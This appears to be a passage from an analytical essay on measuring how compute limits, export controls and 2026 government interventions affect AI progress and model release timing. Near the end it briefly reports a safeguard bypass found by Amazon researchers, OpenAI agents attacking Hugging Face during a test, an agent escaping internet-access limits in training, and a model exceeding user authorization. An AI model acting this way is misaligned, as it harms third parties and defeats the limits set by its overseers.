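All three give the same forecast, which will be right as long as the inputs keep growing as before. They give different estimates of how much the rule would cut next year's progress (by half, by a quarter or not at all), and the five years of data can't show which is right.

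Real inputs aren't perfectly correlated, so a regression gives a single estimate, but an imprecise one. If the correlation between the two inputs is r, the standard error of b is 1 ÷ √(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. A correlation of 0.99 makes it seven times larger. An estimate of 0.25 ± 0.05 would become 0.25 ± 0.35, and the analyst would need about 50 times as many observations to restore the original precision. The forecast's accuracy hardly changes, because an overestimate of b is offset by an underestimate of c.

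The effect of compute is hard to isolate in the historical record because revenue and algorithms improved over the same years that compute grew. Nobody measures the quality of algorithms directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so an error in the estimated effect of compute also makes the estimate for algorithms wrong.

### Comparing models from the same period

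One way round the problem is to compare models released at about the same time, because laboratories release large and small models side by side. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

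ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79, so a model scoring 50% would be expected to score about 69% with ten times the compute. Between the first and last periods, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, which added about 2.9 to the left-hand side of the equation. Algorithmic progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute and added about 0.7. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but only 32% across all 809 models. Even after they allowed for developer and period, some models used compute about 40 times more efficiently than others.

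The regression would show a causal effect only if laboratories chose the size of a training run without regard to anything else that makes a model good. Without that condition, the 80–90% should not be read as the share of progress that a limit on compute would remove. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the condition probably fails, because a laboratory uses the results of small experiments with its algorithms to decide how much compute to use. If the best algorithms get the biggest runs, the regression overstates the effect of compute by including some of the effect of the algorithms. The bias can also go the other way, because a laboratory with better algorithms may need only a modest run to lead the field.

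Whitfill's main example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used past models to estimate how fast algorithms had improved. In simulations based on that study's dates and dataset sizes, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated only 16.5% a year when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much algorithms are assumed to vary between laboratories.

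Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent linking more data to lower error at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated it at around 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that the study greatly underestimated the effect of data and overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. The argument is still a useful warning that regressions on past models can understate the importance of compute as well as overstate it.

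### Models of slower compute growth

A cleaner comparison uses models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses two such families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, as part of a wider model of what happens if compute grows more slowly. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

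The model has two equations. In the first, Y = F(A × C), the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. In the second, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, algorithms improve faster when a laboratory has more compute for experiments, E, and more slowly as good ideas get harder to find. After a while, algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate g,

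growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 from the two families, so doubling the compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

The whole right-hand side is multiplied by g, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. That result depends heavily on the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95, so algorithms contribute nearly as much as training compute. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate while compute growth halved, total growth would fall from 1 + 0.95 to 0.5 + 0.95, or by 26%. If algorithms also depend on researchers, whose numbers keep growing as before, they calculate a fall of about 45%. A milestone six doublings away, which would take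 42 months at the old rate, would take 84 months if total growth halved and about 56 months if it fell by 26%.

| What drives better algorithms | Fall in growth when compute growth halves | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than compute | 26% | 14 months |
| Compute and researchers | About 45% | 34 months |
| Compute alone | 50% | 42 months |

Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because harder milestones fall later in the slowdown. When they allowed for diminishing returns to compute, for which the largest models in their data provide some evidence, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

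The evidence for the direct effect of compute is fairly good. A single slope, fitted to 30 data points from the two families, explains 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers split compute between model size and data. But the comparison within families holds algorithms fixed, so it can't test whether algorithms depend on compute. The assumption about that dependence accounts for the difference between 14 months and 42, and the model bases it on the historical trends, in which compute and the number of researchers grew together.

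The model also assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues' capability index rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and they found that it closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. By their conversion, time horizons would have grown about 3.6-fold a year before that date and almost 13-fold a year after it. If the acceleration is real, the growth rate of compute would also have had to nearly double to stay proportional to that of time horizons.

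### Removing algorithmic improvements one at a time

Researchers can test whether algorithms depend on compute by training models with and without particular improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, testing changes such as newer ways of tracking word order. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed to reach the same accuracy by less than half. All the tested changes together made a small model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the design that language models used before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another.

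These numbers are far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that much of the gap arises because some gains grow with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one that required more compute. They extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, dividing compute better between model size and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted reduces it by a factor of 2.6. Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two, which grow with scale, make up 88% of it on a logarithmic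 scale.

Suppose an algorithm has the same effect as multiplying compute by 200 for a laboratory that uses 10²² FLOP, but only by 100 for one that uses 10²¹. A rule that limits the first laboratory to 10²¹ FLOP would cut its compute tenfold and its effective compute twentyfold. An official who assumed that every laboratory had the 200-fold gain by 2023, whatever its size, would expect effective compute to fall only tenfold and so underestimate the rule's effect.

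The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The saving from dividing compute better was calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that developers followed the published recipes of their day. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that grow with scale and concluded that they were negligible. But it used historical models, whose compute and release dates rose together, so gains that grow with compute would have been hard to tell apart from gains that grow with time. The experiments vary compute directly and are better evidence on this point. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the most valuable improvements depend on compute, while those that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of 3.5.

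Laboratories need compute to discover algorithms as well as to use them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each original paper used. About half could still have been developed under a cap equal to the training compute of the 2019 model GPT-2, or under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, whereas Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may slow it substantially.

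Both could be right, because Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to discover an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much the innovation helps a laboratory that uses it. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine with eight chips, but most of the design's benefit appears in runs hundreds of times larger. A laboratory with a tight cap on compute could have invented the Transformer, or read about it, and gained comparatively little.

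Barnett's count probably understates how much compute discovery requires. It covers published experiments and leaves out failed ones, and it gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer. An innovation that helps only at scale may also look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory with few chips might discard it.

### Replacing compute with researchers

A laboratory that loses access to chips could hire more people to design better experiments. Economists measure how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, laboratories raise the amount of compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and hiring can make up for much of the lost compute. When σ is near zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra researchers could not run more experiments without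 more compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories used far more of it per person, which gives σ = 2.58. This would mean that laboratories can readily replace compute with people. But frontier models also became much larger, so a useful experiment may need more compute than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu used the same data to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that laboratories can hardly replace compute with people at all.

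Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it is the same for every firm and year in their data. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, and according to the press reports that Epoch AI relied on, most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. The first estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently.

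Laboratories can also use AI systems as researchers, and those systems need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the compute that runs them as a separate research input, alongside human labour and compute for experiments. If AI systems do much of the research, a limit on chips reduces the supply of researchers as well as the number of experiments. Even a high σ would then protect a laboratory from that limit less than estimates from the 2014–2024 data imply, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that all research labour in those years was human.

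### American chip controls on China

Whitfill proposes addressing biased regressions by running experiments or finding an instrument, which is something that changes compute without changing the quality of algorithms. American export controls on chips are an obvious candidate. The US government imposed them for reasons unrelated to whether a Chinese laboratory had just found a better algorithm, so they should avoid the bias that arises when laboratories choose their own compute.

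In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 chips to mainland China, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). That October the US government imposed broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall within the first limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department also barred the H20, a later chip made for China. Brookings reports that Chinese customers had bought hundreds of thousands of H20s by then.

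A January 2025 US rule would have required many more countries to get licences for AI chips, but the government rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the US later approved exports of Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. In January 2026 the Chinese government ordered a block on imports of the H200, according to eyeonchina's *Where Are They Now*. Because both governments were restricting the same supply, a fall in Chinese chip purchases after that date can't be attributed to the US rules alone.

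*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites data that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. But shares at one date don't show how much larger Chinese training runs would have been without export controls. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to the controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and much less capital. With less capital, these laboratories would have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

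Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the measure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), puts the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%. Both figures can be true. If the best American model scores 92 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 89.5, the gap is 2.7%, but an American model may have passed 89.5 seven months earlier. The dispute revived in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on one independent index, behind two American models (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

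An essay in Lawfare argues that the controls failed, on the grounds that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening. This compares the current gap with the gap before the controls, rather than with what it would be now without them. Suppose the gap was 12 months before the controls and is 7 months now. If it would have fallen to 3 months without them, the controls added 4 months even though the gap shrank, whereas if it would have fallen to 7 months anyway, they had no effect.

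Economists usually estimate the missing figure from a comparison group that the rule didn't affect. Here that would be developers elsewhere who could still buy the chips, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that only a few countries can train frontier models. American labs are a poor comparison group because Chinese competition and published Chinese methods affect them.

Chinese laboratories also have several ways to soften the controls, and each distorts the estimate differently:

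- Stockpiling delays the effect. A chip bought before a ban keeps working afterwards, so a study that looks one year after the ban may find nothing and a study of the third year may find a lot.
- Smuggling makes compute look lower than it is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, particularly about smuggled chips, although it judges the effect on its own data to be limited.
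- Rented compute abroad doesn't appear in counts of chips in China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls themselves can neither detect chips diverted through third countries nor stop restricted companies from using equivalent compute through cloud services.
- Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a laboratory benefit from compute that someone else paid for. If a Chinese laboratory distils an American model, the lag shrinks without any change in Chinese compute.

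The first three matter a great deal to an analyst estimating what compute causes. Suppose the controls appear to cut a laboratory's compute by one doubling and delay its models by 4 months, which suggests that each doubling is worth 4 months. If smuggled and rented chips replaced half of that lost doubling, the laboratory lost only half a doubling, and each full doubling is worth 8 months. An official who only wants to know what the controls achieved can use the 4-month delay, which already reflects the leaks, but an official designing a stricter rule needs the estimate of 8 months per doubling.

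Even with perfect data on compute, the export controls may not work as an instrument, because they would have to affect capability only through compute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that scarce hardware pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. If so, the controls changed algorithms as well as compute. Better algorithms would then offset some of the capability lost from having fewer chips, and the estimate of compute's effect would be too low.

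Recent econometric work on American restrictions has mostly studied outcomes other than the capability of AI models. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents from the Chinese firms they targeted, though less so for firms that were already strong innovators. This was mainly because the targeted firms collaborated less with American inventors, which is not an effect of compute. By contrast, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compare the finances of restricted firms with those of similar unrestricted ones before and after the restrictions.

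The same design could in principle use AI capability as the outcome. An analyst would compare Chinese laboratories that had many chips before a ban with those that had few, and see whether the second group fell further behind. Both groups face the same domestic chip industry and government, so those influences would largely cancel out. The analyst would still need to know how many chips each laboratory had, including any it had reason to hide, and whether the better-stocked laboratories were already improving faster before the ban.

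## Releases observed under actual rules

The American export controls limited the chips that Chinese laboratories could buy, so they affected any particular release only indirectly. In June 2026 the US government began to intervene in releases directly. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models it had already released, and asked OpenAI to restrict a model it was about to release. An analyst can compare what happened in each case with a forecast made before the government acted, as in the earlier licence example.

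The comparison is only as precise as the forecast. If forecasts typically miss by 20 days in either direction and a model came out 29 days later than forecast, the rule could easily have delayed it by 9 days or by 49. Economists have several study designs for narrowing that range, each relying on a different assumption.

### Event studies and comparison groups

Borri and colleagues ran an event study on the share prices described earlier, comparing a short period around each frontier release with what normally happens. The firms most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% around releases. They also outperformed them by about 0.34% a week when there was no frontier release, so only about 1.4 percentage points of the gap around releases are unusual.

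This design assumes that nothing else important happened in the same few days and that nobody saw the event coming. Share prices react within minutes, so five days is enough. A release takes months to prepare, so an analyst studying release dates needs a much longer window, in which many other things will happen.

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to remove some of those other influences. Suppose American laboratories took 100 days between releases before a licence requirement and 130 days after it. Over the same period, laboratories in a country with no such requirement went from 110 days to 120. The estimated effect is (130 − 100) − (120 − 110) = 20 days.

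This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have slowed by the same 10 days without the licence. An analyst can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, although that doesn't prove they would have continued to. Competition can also distort the estimate. If the foreign laboratories took 5 of their 10 extra days because their American rivals had slowed down, the licence caused a delay of 25 days, which is 5 more than the comparison shows.

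When no single laboratory or country makes a good comparison, a weighted average of several may work. In 2003, the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal estimated the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country by comparing it with a weighted average of other Spanish regions, a method now known as synthetic control. Suppose a laboratory released a model every 90 days before a rule applied to it, while two laboratories not subject to the rule released one every 80 days and every 120 days, respectively. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce the 90 days, since 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 90. After the rule takes effect, the two outside laboratories take 84 and 128 days, so their weighted average is 95. If the laboratory under the rule takes 115 days, the estimated delay is 20 days.

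Matching one number is easy, so a serious study would match several years of releases. The analyst would also have to assume that the same weights would still predict the laboratory's releases after the rule's start date if there were no rule, and that the rule doesn't affect the outside laboratories. To judge whether chance could explain the result, the analyst repeats the calculation for each outside laboratory as if the rule had applied to it. With five outside laboratories, the laboratory under the rule would show the largest delay one time in six by chance.

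### Models still waiting

Like a backtest, a study of a rule will end with some models still waiting for release. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and often use the Kaplan–Meier method to deal with it. On each day when a release occurs, they multiply the share still waiting by

1 − (models released that day ÷ models still under observation).

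Suppose five laboratories each finish a model. Three release theirs after 20, 40 and 60 days, and the other two models are still unreleased when the study ends, after waits of 50 and 70 days. The estimated share still waiting falls to 4/5 on day 20, then to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% on day 40. The model followed for only 50 days then drops out of the calculation, leaving two, so the release on day 60 cuts the share to 60% × 1/2 = 30%. An analyst who averaged only the three releases would report a typical wait of 40 days, although an estimated 60% of models wait longer than that.

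The method assumes that models no longer observed have the same prospects as those still observed. This assumption fails if a laboratory cancels a model, in which case the analyst should count the cancellation as a separate outcome.

### The American interventions of 2026

The June order on voluntary reviews was expected. The White House had dropped the earlier 90-day draft on 21 May, hours before a planned signing ceremony (Lee 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, and the administration had blocked a wider rollout to selected organizations.

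| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and withholds general release |
| 30 April | The administration blocks an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organizations |
| 21 May | The White House cancels the signing of the 90-day draft |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order, with a window of up to 30 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
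| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 25 June | News breaks that officials have asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to selected partners; some US organizations regain Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

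The safest baseline would use only data from before 7 April, when Mythos gave officials a new reason to intervene. But OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.5 at that point, so an analyst would have had to forecast two releases ahead. A mid-May baseline allows a better forecast of GPT-5.6, but some forecasters may already have expected government involvement by then.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

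Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. An official predicting the order's effect from its wording would have expected American users to keep access.

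Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives a rounder figure in its headline. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days. Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that the model was still restricted to a narrow set of American organizations, so an analyst that day should have recorded the wait for other users as at least 27 days.

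The counterfactual is unusually clear because Fable 5 was already out and would almost certainly have stayed available if the government had done nothing. Anthropic might have tightened its safeguards anyway after reading Amazon's report, but it had little reason to switch the model off. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the finding, but even if the finding was more serious than it claims, Anthropic would more likely have added a new safeguard than shut the model down completely.

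The 19 days are therefore a good estimate of how long the order kept Fable 5 from its users, but they don't measure a delay to a new release. A database with one publication date per model would record 9 June for Fable 5 with or without the order. The 19 days also don't capture the whole effect, because Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an added safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

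In mid-June, betting markets implied about a 58–67% chance that US access would return by 1 July, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). A customer deciding whether to switch to another model could use that forecast without knowing what the order had caused. Tech Jacks Solutions also corrected an earlier report that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June. An analyst who relied on that report would have measured a suspension of 6 days instead of 19.

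The suspension may also delay later models, because Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before broad release. This testing may add no delay if it fits into the time Anthropic already takes for its own checks. Otherwise, the June order will have delayed models that did not yet exist when the government issued it.

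### How long the government delayed GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a harder case because nobody knows when OpenAI would have released it without government involvement. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners got access on 26 June, and the public release followed 13 days later.

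Thirteen days is the right estimate if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), supports that reading. The company wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and did not want this process to become the long-term default.

However, the true delay could be shorter, because OpenAI might have started with selected customers even if no official had contacted it. In the same announcement, the company gave its own reasons for a phased release, including the model's large advance in capabilities and the limits of benchmark tests. It also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

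The delay could also be longer than 13 days. The Information reported that OpenAI staff had been showing the model to government agencies for about a month, according to Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*. If the agencies' questions also held up the preview, the model might have been ready for the public before 26 June. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) says OpenAI postponed the launch in June while officials reviewed security risks.

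OpenAI had not released GPT-5.6 when the president signed the order on 2 June. If the order had no effect before then, OpenAI would not have released the model before that date without the order either. The order therefore can't have delayed the general release, on 9 July, by more than 37 days. Assuming government involvement didn't bring the release forward, the delay was between 0 and 37 days.

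Prediction markets provide a baseline from before the order. On the betting website Polymarket, users could bet on whether GPT-5.6 would reach the general public by various dates. Private access did not count. On 30 April, an early market copied in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* put the chance of release by the end of June at 74%. Later odds come from Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released by...?* for 17 May and from Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 31, 2026?* for 23 June.

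| General release by | Odds on 17 May | Odds on 23 June |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 14% | passed |
| 15 June | 77% | passed |
| 30 June | 89% | 14% |
| 10 July | no figure | 52% |
| 17 July | no figure | 80% |
| 31 July | 94% | 94% |

On 17 May, the median of bettors' forecasts for the model's release fell between 31 May and 15 June. The model came out 24 to 39 days after that, on 9 July, and bettors had given only a 6–11% chance to a release that late. This suggests that something unexpected delayed the model, but it doesn't show that the government did, because ordinary technical trouble can also delay a model by a month.

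The figures are also based on very little money, as only $415 had gone into the bet on 15 June. Without that bet, the halfway point could have been anywhere from 31 May to 30 June, and the lateness from 9 to 39 days. Bettors might also have heard rumours of the draft order by 17 May, in which case their forecast already allowed for some delay.

By 23 June the odds of a release by 10 July were 52%, so the median forecast was very close to the actual release date and far more accurate than the one from May. But an analyst who used it as the baseline would conclude that the government had caused almost no delay. The odds of a release by the end of June had fallen by 22 percentage points in the previous day, although the request did not become public until 25 June. Some bettors may have heard about the request early, or they may have noticed that the month was ending without a launch. If they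 had heard about it, their forecast already included the delay the analyst wants to measure.

| Assumed date without government involvement | Reason for choosing it | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI would have run the same preview anyway | 0 days |
| 26 June | OpenAI was ready for a full launch when the preview began | 13 days |
| 31 May to 15 June | Halfway point of the odds on 17 May | 24 to 39 days |
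| 2 June | Earliest date the order could have affected | 37 days at most |

A delay of about two weeks seems more likely than none, because OpenAI publicly attributed the limited preview to the government. The case for a month's delay is weaker because it depends on a thinly traded market having correctly predicted a release several weeks away. An estimate should still include the full range of 0 to 37 days, along with the reasons the middle is more plausible.

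The talks with officials also changed the product, so the release date alone doesn't show their full effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made many changes during a back and forth in which officials raised concerns for it to resolve (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). If those changes made the model safer, OpenAI spent part of the delay on work it might otherwise have done after launch.

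### What the indicators could have shown

The two Anthropic models are a useful test of compute as an indicator because they share an underlying model, so an analyst could not have used training compute to tell them apart. One became available worldwide again on 1 July, while the other remained restricted. The difference came from their safeguards and the government's view of who should have access.

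An analyst also could not have predicted the suspension from compute. Anthropic had the same chips on 13 June as on 11 June, and officials acted because of a report by Amazon researchers. For GPT-5.6, knowing about OpenAI's chips and training runs could have helped an analyst estimate when the model would be complete, but the talks in Washington came after that. Even the safety tests used a modest amount of computing. OpenAI's automated search for ways around its safeguards took more than 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours, or about 70 hours on 10,000 such chips.

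In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. Hiring data would not have shown this change, because a company doesn't need to advertise when it transfers its own staff.

Benchmark scores might have helped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, roughly matched the earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software faults. An analyst following such scores could have guessed that OpenAI's next model would attract attention from security officials. Quartz lists cybersecurity, coding and biology among the capabilities that drew their attention.

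That guess would have been about whether officials would intervene, not how long they would take. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody had defined when the 30-day period started, what could extend it or what happened when it ended. Without those details, an analyst could not have used a high cyber score to estimate a delay in days. The scores might not even have predicted the suspension of Fable 5 if, as Anthropic claims, much weaker models could do what alarmed the government.

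The Polymarket odds differ from other indicators because bettors can use leaks as well as chip orders. A week before 23 April, bettors put the chance of a GPT-5.5 announcement by that date at 64%. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the odds rose to 93% after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Leaks make forecasts more accurate in the last few days, but officials have usually made their decisions by then, so forecasts that rely on leaks come too late to serve as a baseline unaffected by the rule.

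### Delays that developers chose

Developers also hold models back without an order. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, before the administration blocked the wider rollout on 30 April and before the June order. A study that began with the government's action would have attributed Anthropic's own restrictions to officials.

The second half of 2026 has more such cases. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. As it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (a late stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

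On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A week later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorized.

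All of these decisions came after the June order, so an analyst who compared releases before and after June would attribute to the order any delay the decisions caused. Subtracting the two-week training pause wouldn't fix the comparison, because the pause delays a release by two weeks only if unfinished training is holding up the release. If the laboratory uses the time to finish safety tests it needed anyway, the delay could be much shorter.

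Some pauses may also be partly a response to the government. Altman told CNBC in July that a company seeking broad access for a powerful model must be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". If OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it feared an order like the one of 12 June, that decision is part of the effect of government intervention. Safety is the better-supported explanation, because the failed tests and earlier incidents gave OpenAI strong reasons of its own, but outsiders can't measure how much the fear of an order contributed to the decision.

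The shelved model also shows why cancellations need separate treatment. OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether to release the model later, in a changed form or never was a new decision. An analyst studying waits at the end of September therefore could not record it as an October release that was running late.

The government's records could settle some of this, but they are secret. De Mooy notes that nothing in the order requires the government to disclose how it assesses models, and that the administration reportedly told the federal centre that evaluates AI models to stop issuing public reports. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models released in the autumn went through a review, or how long the reviews took. De Mooy recommends publishing yearly statistics on the number, length and results of reviews. With those, an analyst could at least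 separate reviewed models from the rest.

### Approvals in China

China has required something closer to a licence since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. Companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures don't cover models that companies develop without offering them to the Chinese public, so they mainly affect general release in China.

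Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, 168 days later. Google, which did not need a licence, opened a waiting list for its chatbot Bard on 21 March and removed the list on 10 May, 50 days later. The difference of 118 days is a crude and probably unreliable estimate of the delay caused by Chinese approval, because Baidu may have had less computing power to serve users and its model may have needed more work.

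The launch date is stronger evidence. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu AI also opened chatbots to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. These companies had different chips, staff and models, so their own development schedules are unlikely to have produced the same launch date. American drug approvals cluster in a similar way just before review deadlines. An analyst following only chip orders would have had no reason to forecast four launches on one day.

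The cluster shows that approval affected when these services opened, but not by how much, because some of the companies might have been ready in June and others in late August. These services were also the first group that officials approved under the system, and later approvals may have taken more or less time.

### Gaps between American and European releases

Some AI products have reached Europe well after the United States. Comparing European users with American users does not isolate the effect of European law on this delay, since a company may also launch later in Europe because of language, customer support, computing capacity or the work of selling in 27 countries.

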